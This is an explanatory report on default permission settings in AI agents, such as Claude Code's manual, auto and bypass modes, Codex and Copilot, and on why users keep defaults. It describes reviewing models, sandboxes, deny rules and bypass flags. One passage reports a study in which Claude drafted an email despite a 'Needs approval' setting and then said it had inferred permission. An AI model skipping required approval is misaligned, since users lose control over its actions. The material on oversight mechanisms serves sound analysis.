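# Default permission settings in AI agents and how much users delegate

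## What a permission setting decides

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task through a series of actions, such as editing files, running commands or clicking in a browser. Some of those actions are hard to undo, so the companies that make agents build in permission settings, which determine which actions go ahead immediately and which wait for a person's approval. The developer chooses the default setting for new users. On 14 August 2026, Anthropic began changing the default for its coding agent, Claude Code, on the Pro, Max and Team plans (*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, 2026). Users on those plans had approved most actions themselves; under the new default, a second AI model reviews the actions instead. Such a change may alter how much people delegate to their agents, or it may mostly give them the setting they would have chosen anyway.

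### One task under three settings

Suppose a developer asks Claude Code to fix a failing test. The agent reads several files to find the fault, edits two of them, and installs a package that the project lists but the machine lacks. It then runs the test suite and, with a single command, commits the fix and pushes it to the remote repository, the shared copy of the code that colleagues work from. The permission mode, a setting that applies during a session, determines which kinds of action the agent can take without prompting the developer.

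| Action | Manual mode | Auto mode | Bypass mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read files in the project | Runs | Runs | Runs |
| Edit two files | A prompt for each | Runs | Runs |
| Install a listed package | Prompt | Second model reviews it; normally runs | Runs |
| Run the test suite | Prompt | Second model reviews it; normally runs | Runs |
| Commit and push | Prompt | Second model reviews it; normally runs | Runs |

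In Manual mode, the small job produces five permission prompts. In each, the agent asks the user to approve or reject one action before taking it. Anthropic's *Configure permissions* reproduces the prompt for a test run, which shows a short description ("Run the test suite"), the exact command, the question "Do you want to proceed?" and four possible answers: yes; yes, and don't ask again for commands of that form; yes, and switch to auto mode; and no. Choosing "don't ask again" creates an allow rule, which lets a named type of action run without a prompt. A rule for a shell command applies in all later sessions in that repository, but permission for file edits ends with the session.

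In auto mode the developer probably sees no prompt. The reads and the two edits skip review, because edits inside the project folder count as routine, and the second model reviews the rest. According to Anthropic's documentation, that model by default lets the agent install packages that the project declares and push to the repository where it is working. It would block a force push, which overwrites history on the shared copy, unless the user had specifically asked for one.

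Bypass mode has no prompts or review, so a force push would run without approval. There are a few exceptions, such as a command to delete the user's whole home directory, and Anthropic recommends the mode only for isolated environments. Isolation is separate from the permission mode, which determines whether an action waits for approval. A sandbox provides isolation through a technical boundary around files and networks that limits what an action can reach once it runs.

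Other coding agents offer similar choices. Cursor and OpenAI's Codex both have an Auto-review mode. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) finds three common arrangements across current systems: users approve each action, a model reviews actions, or users write rules in advance.

### Three things a user can hand over

*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) includes the transfer of authority, as well as work, in its definition of delegation. It lists the duration of a task, how detailed the request is, the autonomy granted and the monitoring as separate dimensions. *Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026) adds that users who delegate give up a good deal of discretion whether or not they mean to, because an instruction such as "fix a piece of code" leaves the method open.

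For permission settings, it is useful to separate three things: who carries out the actions, who decides whether they may happen, and how large the task is. The failing test example shows that these can change separately. If the developer switches from Manual to auto mode, the agent still makes the same two edits, installation and push, and the task is still one failing test, but a second model now decides whether each action may happen instead of the developer. The developer could also enlarge the task while staying in Manual mode, by asking the agent to rewrite the entire test suite. In any mode, the developer can take back part of the execution by telling the agent not to push and typing that command by hand.

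A count of sessions in auto mode measures one part of delegation. If the count doubles, agents aren't necessarily doing more work.

In practice, though, the parts affect one another. A large task in Manual mode produces many approval prompts, and someone has to stay at the keyboard to answer them. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026), which introduced the new mode, says that every file write and shell command previously asked for approval. By August, the company was telling users that auto mode made it more practical to leave an agent running for hours on a large task. If users do so, the approval setting also changes the size of the tasks they delegate.

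A permission mode can also affect more than permissions. According to Anthropic's documentation, auto mode encourages the agent to keep working without stopping for clarifying questions. A developer who switches to it to avoid permission prompts therefore also leaves the agent some small decisions about what the task is.

### Defaults and limits

A default is the option that applies if the user does nothing; here, the mode in which a new session starts. *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (2026) gives the standard account from behavioural research, in which a preselected option takes effect unless the person actively chooses otherwise. (Claude Code's own settings files complicate the vocabulary, since there the word "default" is the technical name for Manual mode, even though most new sessions now start in auto mode.)

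Users can change a default but not a limit. The economists' term "nudge" rests on the same distinction. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) summarises Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein's definition of a nudge as something that shifts behaviour without removing options or altering incentives. The textbook case is automatic enrolment in a pension plan that employees can leave, which in one well-known American example raised participation among new hires from 49% to 86%.

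An organisation's administrator can use managed settings, which apply to all its users, to impose either a default or a restriction, and the two kinds of setting look much alike. An administrator can choose the mode in which everybody's sessions start, which a developer can still change with a keystroke. An administrator can also disable auto mode or bypass mode, and according to Anthropic's documentation, individual developers cannot override that choice. The program enforces these rules, not the model, so a developer cannot get around them by asking the agent.

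Some products have both default settings and fixed limits. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes a platform where coding agents help scientists run computational workflows. By default, the agents can edit files in the user's project folders without asking but need approval for riskier writes. The user can turn off confirmation for routine shell commands, but submitting a workflow always triggers a confirmation prompt.

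The distinction matters when interpreting evidence. If nobody at a bank uses auto mode because the bank has disabled it, we can't infer from their behaviour what they prefer or how strongly a default keeps people from switching. Real defaults also differ in how easy they are to leave. The effort, attention or worry involved in leaving is the switching cost, and in Claude Code it varies a lot with the mode the user switches to. Switching from auto to Manual mode takes one key combination. To use bypass mode, a user must enable it before the session starts and, the first time, accept a warning about responsibility for whatever happens.

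### Autonomy as a design decision

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) argues that an agent's abilities do not determine how independently it works. The paper defines autonomy as the extent to which developers design an agent to operate without user involvement. It distinguishes autonomy from capability, which is how well the agent performs on benchmarks, and from agency, which is the capacity to form an intention and carry it out and depends partly on the tools available. For example, a program that can only use a calculator but runs all day unsupervised has more autonomy and less agency than an agent that has many tools but keeps checking with its user.

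Their argument relies on one worked example. They keep the model, tools, computer and request the same and vary only the user's role. The request is for help understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States since 2022.

As an *operator*, the user plans and drives the research, and the agent suggests search queries or summarises a report on demand. A *collaborator* edits a plan the agent has drafted, does some of the work, such as the data analysis, and can take over the agent's share at any time. When the user is a *consultant*, the agent leads and asks which literature to pursue further. The user can comment, pause the agent or request changes, but may be unable to take over the work. An *approver* hears from the agent only when it meets a problem it cannot resolve alone, such as a login page, or when an action is consequential enough to need approval. An *observer*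 can only read the activity log and press an emergency off-switch.

The example shows that one agent can operate at any of the five levels, though not that the results would be equally good at each. Feng and colleagues grant that capability influences autonomy, and their proposed measure of autonomy also depends on it. An evaluator first runs the agent on a set of tasks with no help, then adds user involvement one level at a time until the agent passes a chosen accuracy threshold. The level at which it passes becomes its autonomy rating, so a weak agent would get a low rating simply because it was weak. A later, more cautious framework, *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026), uses an assessment of capability to inform, but not determine, the autonomy an organisation allows, and sets a highest permitted level of autonomy for each level of capability. It seems more defensible to treat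 capability this way, as a limit within which developers choose how much autonomy to allow.

Claude Code's modes are an example of such a choice, since the same model with the same tools can fix the same test in any of them. They fit the five roles only loosely, because each role sets how much the user plans and how much they approve, while a permission mode mostly changes how much they approve. A developer in Manual mode approves actions far more often than an approver does but, unlike an operator, leaves the planning to the agent. Auto mode comes closer to the approver's role, because prompts return when the second model has blocked three actions in a row or twenty in a session. Bypass mode resembles the observer's role, except that the developer can still interrupt and redirect the work.

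### Two readings of the same behaviour

Feng and colleagues show that developers have a choice to make. There are two plausible accounts of whether that choice changes what users do.

One view is that the default causes much of the delegation. Most people don't take the time to study permission modes, so they start with the default, get used to it, and come to see it as the normal way to work. A few product teams then determine, for a very large number of people, who decides whether an agent may take an action.

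The other account starts from the differences between a coding agent and a pension form. An employee may see the enrolment form only once, while a developer in Manual mode sees permission prompts many times a day. Many of those prompts include a way to stop being asked, and the developer usually knows how to change a setting. On this account, users soon choose the settings they want, and companies watch the usage data and change the default to match. When Anthropic announced its change, it reported that 25% of interactive sessions were already starting in bypass mode, which nobody gets by default.

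Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) offers both explanations for why experienced users delegate more. While Manual mode was the default, people with fewer than 50 sessions let all actions run without manual approval about 20% of the time, and by 750 sessions the figure was over 40%. The main text suggests that part of the rise may reflect users configuring the product to suit their preferences as they become familiar with it. A footnote adds that some of the rise may reflect the product's design, because the default settings pushed new users towards approving each action. Both explanations can be true, since the default could have kept the rate near 20% among new users, many of whom could later have changed the setting to suit their preferences.

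The two accounts predict different results when a default changes. Suppose there are 100 users, of whom 60 would choose auto mode and 40 Manual mode if the program made them choose before starting. If preference alone determines the mode, about 60 end up in auto mode whichever mode is the default. If instead half of each group always keep the default, only 30 end up in auto mode when Manual mode is the default, because only half of the 60 who prefer auto mode switch to it. When auto mode is the default, 80 end up in it: those same 30 and the 50 who never switch. The difference of 50 percentage points is the default effect, the change in the share of people who end up with an option when it becomes the default. In this simple case it equals the share of users who never switch, whatever the preferences of the rest.

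The timing of changes in behaviour should also depend on whether the default or users' preferences determine how much they delegate. If the default does, the jump when the developer changes it will last, and people who joined just after the change will still behave differently months later from people who joined just before. If preferences do, many users will have left the old default before the developer changes it, and those who dislike the new one will gradually switch back. Reversing the change should move behaviour about as far in the opposite direction if the default determines delegation, but hardly at all if preferences do.

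It is less clear how a new default would affect the other parts of delegation. If people were going to use auto mode anyway, making it the default saves them a keystroke, and they go on giving the agent the same tasks. If the default moves people who would have stayed in Manual mode, some may start setting larger tasks because they no longer have to answer prompts, while others may keep asking the agent to fix one test at a time.

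Real cases are harder to interpret than the invented one because leaving a default isn't always a sign of preference. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 for *Let the Agent Do It?*, and they warn that repeated approval may reflect fatigue instead. The same doubt applies to a developer who turns on bypass mode to make the prompts stop. That developer has left the default, but might not have looked for bypass mode if the default had been less tiresome.

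Preferences can also form through use. A developer who starts in auto mode and is happy with it a year later might have chosen it on the first day, or might have learned to like it because it was already on. Finding out which requires comparing that developer with a similar one who started in Manual mode, rather than watching the same developer for longer.

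## How permission settings work in current agents

The companies that build agents also decide how hard it is to change the default, which partly determines how many users keep it. They choose which modes exist, where the setting is, how long a change lasts and what options users get at a permission prompt.

### Layers of control in Claude Code

Claude Code applies its controls in a fixed order. When the agent proposes an action, the program first looks for a rule that covers it. If no rule applies, the permission mode determines whether the action runs, waits for the user or goes to a second model for review. If the action is a shell command (a typed instruction that runs another program), a sandbox may then limit what it can reach. An administrator's managed settings override all of these controls.

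There are three kinds of rule. A deny rule blocks a type of action in every mode, including bypass mode. An ask rule forces a prompt, even in auto mode, and an allow rule lets the action run without one. A narrow allow rule, such as one for running the test suite, still applies in auto mode. But according to Anthropic's documentation, entering auto mode suspends any allow rule that would let the agent run arbitrary code, such as one that approves every shell command, and leaving auto mode restores it.

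Allow rules make it harder to tell from the mode how much a user has delegated. A developer who has spent months in Manual mode may have approved so many commands in advance that few prompts remain, while a new user in the same mode is prompted for nearly every command. Saved rules tend to stay narrow, because Claude Code offers "don't ask again" only when the prompt can show everything the new rule would allow. Users have to write broader rules by hand.

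An instruction typed to the agent is weaker than a rule. If a developer in auto mode writes "don't push", the reviewing model will treat that as a reason to block a push. But the model finds the instruction by rereading the conversation at each check, so the instruction stops working if the program shortens a long conversation and drops that message. Anthropic recommends a deny rule to anyone who needs a guarantee. Soldani (2026), in *Claude Code Complete User Handbook*, also distinguishes advice to the agent from controls that the software enforces, and argues that confusing the two is the most common cause of loss of control, though that ranking is a practitioner's judgement.

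In Claude Code, an allow rule in a settings file cannot pre-approve changes to the folder where a repository keeps its history, the scripts that run when a terminal opens, or most of the agent's own configuration. If the agent could freely edit its permission file, it could give itself more freedom than the user had granted.

The sandbox takes effect last, after a command is approved. It blocks network access by default. In auto mode, the agent lists the internet hosts that a command needs, and the second model reviews them along with the command. Approval opens those hosts for that command only. A sandboxed command can still delete the project folder, because the folder is inside the sandbox's boundary. By default, the agent can also retry a sandboxed command outside the sandbox, and an allow rule or bypass mode can approve the retry without a prompt. A strict setting turns off these retries.

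Changes to managed settings take effect in sessions that are already running. If an administrator disables auto mode, developers can no longer cycle to it, and any session in auto mode leaves it when the new setting arrives. Soldani describes managed policy as the only one of these controls that a user cannot unset. His first question for organisations is which mode each group of staff should start in and who may change it.

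### The six modes

Besides Manual, auto and bypass mode, Claude Code has three modes with narrower uses. Their names in the program are acceptEdits, plan and dontAsk.

| Mode | What runs without a prompt | What happens to other actions | How to enter it during a session |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | Reading project files; a fixed set of read-only commands | Prompt | One press of Shift+Tab from auto mode |
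| acceptEdits | The same, plus edits and common file commands inside the project | Prompt | One press from Manual mode |
| plan | Reading and exploring | No edits until the user approves a plan | Two presses from Manual mode, or type `/plan` |
| auto | Reading; edits inside the project | Second model reviews them | Three presses from Manual mode, or an option in a prompt |
| dontAsk | What Manual mode runs unprompted, plus anything an allow rule covers | Denied | Not available; set it at launch |
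| bypass | Almost everything | A few still prompt or fail | Available only if enabled at launch |

AcceptEdits suits developers who would rather read all the changes at the end than approve each one. It lets the agent edit, copy, move and delete files inside the project without asking. In plan mode, the agent researches a task and proposes how to do it. When auto mode is available, the second model normally reviews the shell commands the agent uses for research, so a planning session may produce few permission prompts.

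The dontAsk mode is for unattended automated jobs. It blocks any action that would otherwise cause a prompt, so the agent can do only what the user has approved in advance. Fewer prompts therefore don't always mean more delegation. A developer who switches from Manual mode to dontAsk mode could go from dozens of prompts a day to none while giving the agent less authority.

In manual mode, users can also steer the agent by attaching a comment to their answer on most permission prompts, according to Anthropic's guide to permissions. The agent normally stops when a user rejects a command, but if the rejection includes a comment, it continues in a new direction. Users who switch to auto mode can still interrupt and type a message, but they lose these regular opportunities to redirect the agent.

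### How a session gets its starting mode

Claude Code checks three places for a new terminal session's mode and uses the first mode it finds. It first checks for a flag, an option typed after the command that starts the program. It then checks the user, project and administrator settings files, which can specify a starting mode. If neither the flag nor the files set a mode, it uses the built-in default.

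A project's settings file overrides the user's own, so a team can make everyone on a project start in plan mode. Anthropic has restricted project files' control over the more permissive modes. If a project file specifies bypass mode, the session starts in Manual mode instead. Without that restriction, the settings file in a stranger's repository could switch off all the permission prompts for a developer who downloaded it.

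Specifying auto mode in a project file does not directly turn it on. According to Anthropic's documentation, however, it makes the program skip the user's personal setting and use the built-in default, which is now auto mode for most interactive sessions. A developer who has saved Manual mode as a personal preference could therefore start in auto mode in that project.

The built-in default depends on how someone runs the program. In recent versions, interactive sessions in a terminal or in the code editor VS Code start in auto mode on every plan. Unattended runs start in Manual mode, and since nobody is there to answer, any action that needs approval fails unless the user has arranged approval beforehand. Sessions also start in Manual mode in organisations that use Anthropic's configuration for HIPAA, the American health privacy law, and terminal users there see a notice that Shift+Tab switches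 modes. If auto mode is unavailable, for instance because the chosen model doesn't support it, the session falls back to Manual mode.

When Anthropic changed the default, people who had saved a different starting mode in their personal settings kept it. On the Pro, Max, Ultra and Team plans, these users see a one-time prompt to switch to auto mode, and their setting stays the same if they decline. People without a saved mode start in auto mode and see a notice about it the first time. The notice appears once in the terminal, but in VS Code it stays until the user dismisses it. The new default therefore took effect automatically only for people without a saved mode, while those who saw the prompt made something closer to an active choice.

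### What switching takes

One key press switches from auto mode to Manual mode, but returning to auto mode requires cycling through acceptEdits and plan mode, as well as bypass mode if the user enabled it at launch. Neither switch requires confirmation.

Those key presses change the mode only for the current session. To start every session in Manual mode, a user has to add a line to a settings file, which is easy for a programmer but requires knowing that the setting exists. Users who prefer Manual mode but haven't edited the file must remember to press the key each session. If they forget, the session stays in auto mode, so the default can affect even people who know how to change it.

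The program also offers users a switch from Manual mode to auto mode more often than the reverse. In Manual mode, where auto mode is available, most prompts for a shell command include the answer "Yes, and switch to auto mode". The offer comes just when the interruption is most noticeable. It doesn't appear on prompts forced by an ask rule, because auto mode would show those too. In auto mode, the status bar shows the current mode, but the program doesn't regularly offer to return to Manual mode. Even when the second model has blocked so many actions that the program starts prompting again, approving the prompted action resumes auto mode.

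A developer who accepts the offer leaves Manual mode at the program's suggestion, which affects how to interpret the switch. But the offer cannot explain the switching that Anthropic saw before it changed the default on 14 August. It requires version 2.1.247 of Claude Code, and Soldani was still checking his handbook against version 2.1.246 on 26 August.

Users face a similar choice when the agent presents a plan. They can approve it and use auto mode, approve it and check each edit by hand, or keep planning. If auto mode is unavailable, the first option becomes automatic acceptance of edits, and if the user launched the session with bypass mode enabled, it becomes a switch to bypass mode. In each case, the option at the top of the list gives the agent the most approval power that the session allows. If a developer who began in Manual mode picks it, the agent will carry out the plan in a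 different mode.

Bypass mode is harder to enter. The best-known way is to start Claude Code with the flag `--dangerously-skip-permissions`, although a neutrally worded flag, `--permission-mode bypassPermissions`, does the same thing. The first time, the program shows a warning and closes if the user declines it. On Mac and Linux, it won't start in bypass mode with full system privileges unless it detects that it is inside a sandbox.

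Users make most of that effort only once. Claude Code remembers that a user has accepted the warning, and the user can save bypass mode as the starting mode in a personal settings file. Every later session then starts in bypass mode without further effort. The sessions that Anthropic counted as starting in bypass mode may therefore include many in which the user made no new decision. Some users may have chosen the mode months earlier and kept it, much as others keep the company's default.

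Even there, a prompt protects the home directory and other critical folders. In a terminal, Claude Code refuses the command if nobody answers the prompt within two minutes. To remove the prompt, a user must set a variable whose name includes "EVEN_MORE_DANGEROUSLY" before starting the program.

### Codex and other coding agents

OpenAI's Codex has separate settings for several things that Anthropic combines in a mode. The sandbox setting determines what a command can technically reach, and the approval policy determines when the agent must stop and ask. A third setting determines whether the user or a reviewing model answers. The user answers by default, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* as of June 2026.

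Users can combine approval and sandbox settings freely. Codex can run without asking for approval in a sandbox that prevents it from changing any files, so it never interrupts the user but can do very little. It can also run with neither prompts nor a sandbox, through the flag `--dangerously-bypass-approvals-and-sandbox` or its alias `--yolo`, which removes most of the friction created by the long name.

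In a folder under version control, which keeps a history of changes, Codex recommends a setting that lets the agent read and edit files and run commands inside the project without asking. The agent must ask before it edits files elsewhere or uses the network. In other folders, Codex recommends read-only access. It may also start in read-only mode until the user marks the folder as trusted.

Under the version-controlled setting, fixing the failing test from earlier would probably trigger two prompts. One would be for installing the missing package, which needs network access. The other would be for committing and pushing, which needs both network access and write access to the repository's history, which the sandbox protects. The two edits and the test run go ahead without prompts because they stay inside the sandbox. The same job takes five prompts in Claude Code's Manual mode and normally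 none in auto mode. Codex users still approve actions by default, but far fewer than Manual mode users do, because the sandbox makes it safer to let routine actions through.

If a user turns on Codex's reviewing model, it handles only those same two requests. OpenAI's *权限*, the Chinese edition of its guide to permission modes, explains that changing the reviewer does not enlarge the sandbox. In Claude Code's auto mode, the second model checks most shell commands, including ones that a sandbox would contain. A comparison of how many people use Codex's "auto-review" and Claude Code's "auto mode" would therefore need to account for the different amounts of review they involve.

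The options have changed quickly. A Codex CLI flag called `--full-auto` let the agent work inside the project without prompts. The program's help text never listed the flag, but many people used it in scripts because it was the easiest way to run the agent unattended. OpenAI first made it print a warning and had removed it by the end of August (Vaughan, 2026, *Codex CLI Permission Hardening*). The company also withdrew the "untrusted" policy, which let only known-safe read operations run automatically. In early August it had added a flag named `--approve-for-me`, which turns on the reviewing model at launch without any change to a settings file (Vaughan, 2026, *Codex CLI v0.147.0*). This makes leaving the default easier for anyone who wants a model to approve actions.

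OpenAI's desktop app for ChatGPT uses the same controls but adds a step. "Ask for approval" is always available, and TechFinitive's *Should you hand control of your computer to ChatGPT Work?* (2026) confirms that it is the default. To use the reviewing model or full access, the user must first enable that mode in the app's settings, which adds it to a menu, and then select it there.

| Product | Starting mode | Most permissive mode | Steps to reach it | Administrator controls | Checked |
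|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Auto in interactive sessions; Manual in unattended runs | Bypass | Launch flag or saved setting; accept a warning the first time | Set the starting mode; disable auto or bypass | Nov 2026 |
| Codex, command line | Free inside the project, user approves the rest; read-only in some folders | No sandbox or approvals | Launch with `--yolo` | Limit the permitted access profiles and reviewers | Jun–Jul 2026 |
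| ChatGPT desktop app | Ask for approval | Full access | Enable it in settings, then select it from a menu | Disable modes | Sep 2026 |
| GitHub Copilot in VS Code | Default level, with approvals | Allow all | Type `/yolo`, or change one setting for all projects | Unconfirmed | Jun 2026 |
| goose | Autonomous | Autonomous | None | Unconfirmed | Jul 2026 |

In Copilot, GitHub's coding assistant, the difference between a temporary and a lasting change is unusually clear. Microsoft's *Manage approvals and permissions* describes a typed command, `/yolo`, that removes approvals for the current session, and another that restores them. A separate setting removes approvals in every project on the machine and remains in effect after the session ends. Microsoft recommends the session command unless the user really needs the global setting. A survey that asked people whether they had ever turned approvals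 off would therefore mix two rather different decisions.

The open-source agent goose starts in autonomous mode, and users who want to approve its actions have to change the setting. This shows that agents don't technically need to require approval by default. But people who choose goose may already be more willing than others to let an agent work alone, so their behaviour is weak evidence of how Claude Code users would respond to the same default.

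Administrator controls differ in how they treat new options that the developer adds. In OpenAI's *Permissions*, an administrator can list the access profiles that staff may use, and Codex denies every profile not on the list, including any that OpenAI adds later. Anthropic's switches are opt-out, so auto mode is available to organisations unless an administrator turns it off. An organisation that takes no action will therefore follow Anthropic's choices as they change, while the profiles allowed by a Codex list stay the same until somebody edits it.

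Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, surveyed a wider group of 21 production systems in April 2026, mostly through official documentation and public reports. They found that 16 let someone set boundaries such as permitted folders, 15 asked for approval during a task and 14 supported written policies. In Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, users could write rules in ordinary language for the agent to interpret, and administrators could set rules that the system enforced. Google's Gemini CLI, a coding agent for the terminal, read its policies from a configuration file and enforced them with ordinary software instead of a model. The survey doesn't record which mode either product starts in.

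Wang and colleagues treat this agreement among independently built systems as a natural experiment, and conclude that human participation in security decisions is indispensable. They note that no system in their sample relied on a language model alone to decide whether an action was safe. But their evidence is too weak to support that conclusion. They counted the mechanisms each product contains, without measuring which are on by default or how often people use them. Claude Code contains approval prompts in both April and November, for example, yet a new user in November may rarely see one. Developers may also have relied on human approval because reviewing models weren't yet good enough. Four months after the survey, one of the companies in it made a reviewing model its default.

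When a user clicks "always allow", the agent can do more without asking, and Wang and colleagues found no production system with a principled way to narrow those permissions again. Permissions can therefore accumulate over months even if the user's general attitude to delegation stays the same. This could partly explain the rise in automatic approval among experienced Claude Code users, since ordinary use doesn't remove old permissions as fast as it adds new ones.

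### Browser agents and connected accounts

Coding agents mostly work on files, where version control can often undo a mistake. An agent that controls a browser, or a chatbot with access to somebody's email, can send a message that the user can't take back. Yet in mid-2026, these products often had less detailed permission settings than coding agents did.

Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, tested five products in late May and early June: the Claude chatbot, Anthropic's desktop agent Claude Cowork, ChatGPT's ordinary chat mode, ChatGPT's agent mode and Codex. They set up each product in a clean environment with a new account, connected a Gmail account made for the experiment or a local folder, and asked it to do tasks such as drafting and sending an email. They repeated the tasks under every available setting, then withdrew the permission to check whether the agent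 lost access.

In ChatGPT's chat mode, the researchers had to approve every action that a permission covered, and they found no way to turn the prompts off or grant approval in advance. Agent mode, which controlled a remote browser, had no permission settings for that browser. It could open Gmail there without asking, although ChatGPT needed permission to do so through a connected account. Users of agent mode had no cautious default to keep or change, so the mode's popularity would not show how people choose between permission settings.

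The Claude chatbot let users choose "Always allow", "Blocked" or "Needs approval" for each type of action on a connected account. With "Needs approval" selected, Claude still created an email draft without asking. The browser's log showed that the request was tagged as not requiring approval. When Michael and Roesner asked why, Claude replied that it had inferred permission from their request. A model's account of its own behaviour is poor evidence, but the log supports the finding that Claude skipped approval, and the researchers reproduced the result at least three times in June and July. They reported it to Anthropic on 2 July.

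An unsent draft does little harm. The more serious problem is that the user had no setting that always prompted them, because the only alternatives were to always allow the action or block it. This also makes settings harder to use as data. Someone who selects "Needs approval" clearly wants to decide personally, and a record of settings would count them as doing so even though a model made some of the decisions.

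Once the researchers had let Claude Cowork read or delete files in a folder, they could not revoke that access from within the app. A new session started without the permission, but the old session stayed in the history and still had it when they reopened it. Codex did better in this respect. Its reviewing model was off at the start and had a visible switch, though users could only switch it for every tool in the session at once.

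These tests covered two companies, and the researchers could only observe closed products from outside. An earlier study of 18 web agents by Zhang and Wang, presented at the CHI conference on human-computer interaction in April 2026, suggests that the problems are more widespread. According to Michael and Roesner's summary, the study found that permissions were too coarse, that options for revoking access were missing or deceptive, and that the system could give an agent broader access than users had authorised during an interaction. Cowork's old sessions fit this last finding.

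Some of this has changed since the tests. By September, OpenAI's help pages described separate permission settings for each account connected to ChatGPT, with a "Default" option that restores the setting the account would otherwise inherit. Before some actions, ChatGPT also shows a card that lets the user allow or decline the step. Michael and Roesner's finding that ChatGPT's chat mode offered no such control is therefore probably out of date. But these settings apply to connected apps, so they don't by themselves resolve the problem with the remote browser, through which the agent reached the same email.

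Codex's reviewing model, when turned on, can now approve visits to new websites, but requests to control an application on the user's computer still go directly to the user, according to OpenAI's documentation from May. A person who turns on automatic review therefore delegates decisions about websites but not about applications, without choosing separately for each.

Anthropic has moved its browser extension, Claude in Chrome, towards the same three choices as Claude Code. In August, Anthropic's guide listed "Manually approve" (previously "Ask before acting"), "Automatically approve" and "Skip all approvals" (previously "Act without asking"). All three are in one drop-down menu beside the message box, even "Skip all approvals", which has neither prompts nor review. The equivalent mode in Claude Code requires a restart with a special option or a saved setting, so users' willingness to skip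 approvals could look quite different in the two products simply because of where Anthropic put the control.

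## Why people keep defaults, and how large the effect is

The effort of changing a setting only partly explains why people keep defaults. Researchers have found that people kept default pension plans and search engines they could have left within minutes, but also that some defaults made no difference. How strongly default permission settings affect users depends on why people keep defaults.

### Three causes

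Dinner, Johnson and colleagues (2011) distinguish three reasons people keep defaults in *Partitioning Default Effects*. One is effort. Changing a default may require finding a form or menu, and it also requires working out what one wants, which can take longer than the change itself. For instance, a developer considering switching out of auto mode first has to decide whether it is safe enough for the work.

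People may also take the default as advice from whoever chose it, which psychologists call implied endorsement. If new sessions start in auto mode, a user might infer that Anthropic's engineers consider it safe. That inference can be sensible, since the company has seen far more sessions than any user.

The remaining cause is that people treat the default as something they already have, and a loss tends to weigh more with them than a gain of the same size. A developer who starts in Manual mode would have to give up control over each command to get fewer interruptions in auto mode, while one who starts in auto mode would see the added interruptions of Manual mode as the loss and the control as the gain.

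Dinner and colleagues tested these causes with a choice between light bulbs. They asked adults from an online panel to imagine that a contractor had remodelled their home and fitted 18 bulbs. The bulbs were either incandescent ($9 in all) or more efficient compact fluorescent ones ($54), and the contractor offered to swap them for the other kind without charging for labour. In the first experiment, with 190 participants, 44% chose incandescent bulbs when those were already installed, compared with 20% when fluorescent bulbs were installed. A second experiment with 126 people gave similar results, about 47% and 24%.

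The participants also wrote down their thoughts about the decision and marked each one as favouring one bulb or the other. They tended to list the advantages of whichever bulb was already in place first, and to list more of them. These lists predicted their choices. Whether they said they had followed the contractor's apparent wishes did not predict their choices, and neither did the time they took. In the second experiment, the faster half kept the default 57% of the time and the slower half 62%. A question about whether they had picked the easier option gave mixed results.

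In a third experiment, the researchers controlled the order of those thoughts. The default shifted choices by 39 percentage points when people first had to give reasons for choosing the bulb already in place. When they had to start with reasons for the other bulb, the shift was only 7 points, which could easily have been chance.

This is good evidence that a starting point can shape what comes to mind, although the choice was hypothetical. It is weaker evidence against the other causes. The contractor in the story did all the work, so effort had little chance to affect the choice. Dinner and colleagues expect effort to matter more when a decision is hard, and endorsement to matter more when the choice has social significance.

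How to weaken the effect also depends on why people keep the default. Making it easier to switch helps only those who are put off by the effort. If users stay in auto mode because they take it as Anthropic's advice, a shorter key combination will make very little difference, but they might switch much more often if the company said plainly when it considers the mode unsuitable.

### A simple model of switching

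Suppose a user values auto mode over Manual mode by an amount *v*, which is negative for somebody who prefers Manual. Leaving the default has a switching cost of *k*. If Manual mode is the default, the user switches to auto mode only when *v* is greater than *k*. If auto mode is the default, the user switches to Manual mode only when *v* is less than −*k*. A user whose *v* lies between −*k* and *k* keeps whichever mode the developer chose, and everybody else ends up in the mode they prefer. The default effect is therefore the share of users in that band:

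default effect = P(−*k* ≤ *v* ≤ *k*)

Suppose there are 100 users, and we measure *v* in minutes of effort. Sixty prefer auto mode and 40 prefer Manual mode, but some care much more than others. Switching away from the default takes each user five minutes.

| Users | Value of auto over Manual (*v*) | Mode if Manual is the default | Mode if auto is the default |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | +30 minutes | Auto | Auto |
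| 30 | +3 minutes | Manual | Auto |
| 15 | −3 minutes | Manual | Auto |
| 25 | −30 minutes | Manual | Manual |
| **Total in auto mode** | | **30** | **75** |

The default effect is 45 percentage points, because 45 of the 100 users keep whichever default they are given. If the developer cut the time it takes to switch to two minutes, everyone would use the mode they prefer, and 60 people would use auto mode under either default. Raising the time from five minutes to 20 would change nothing, because nobody's preference is worth between five and 20 minutes to them. The size of the effect depends on how many people are close to indifferent as well as on how hard it is to switch, so you can't predict it from the number of key presses alone.

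In this model, a default can move many people, but only those who don't much mind which mode they use. When the developer changes the default from Manual to auto, 45 people move. Of these, 30 get the mode they slightly prefer and 15 lose it. None of the 15 loses anything worth more than five minutes of their time, or they would have switched back.

Switching takes effort once, while the benefit of a better setting builds up with use. If auto mode saves a user ten seconds each working day, five minutes spent switching is recovered after 30 working days. Heavy users should therefore be fairly quick to change a default they dislike, provided they do this calculation and act on it.

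### Evidence for large effects

The earlier pension example comes from the best-known study, Madrian and Shea's *The Power of Suggestion* (2001), which compared employees hired before and after a company introduced automatic enrolment. Participation rose by 37 percentage points, and many of the automatically enrolled employees also kept the company's default contribution rate and investment fund, a combination few earlier employees had picked. The default therefore influenced whether people saved, how much they saved, and where the money went. Permission modes can bundle choices in the same way, as auto mode does with clarifying questions.

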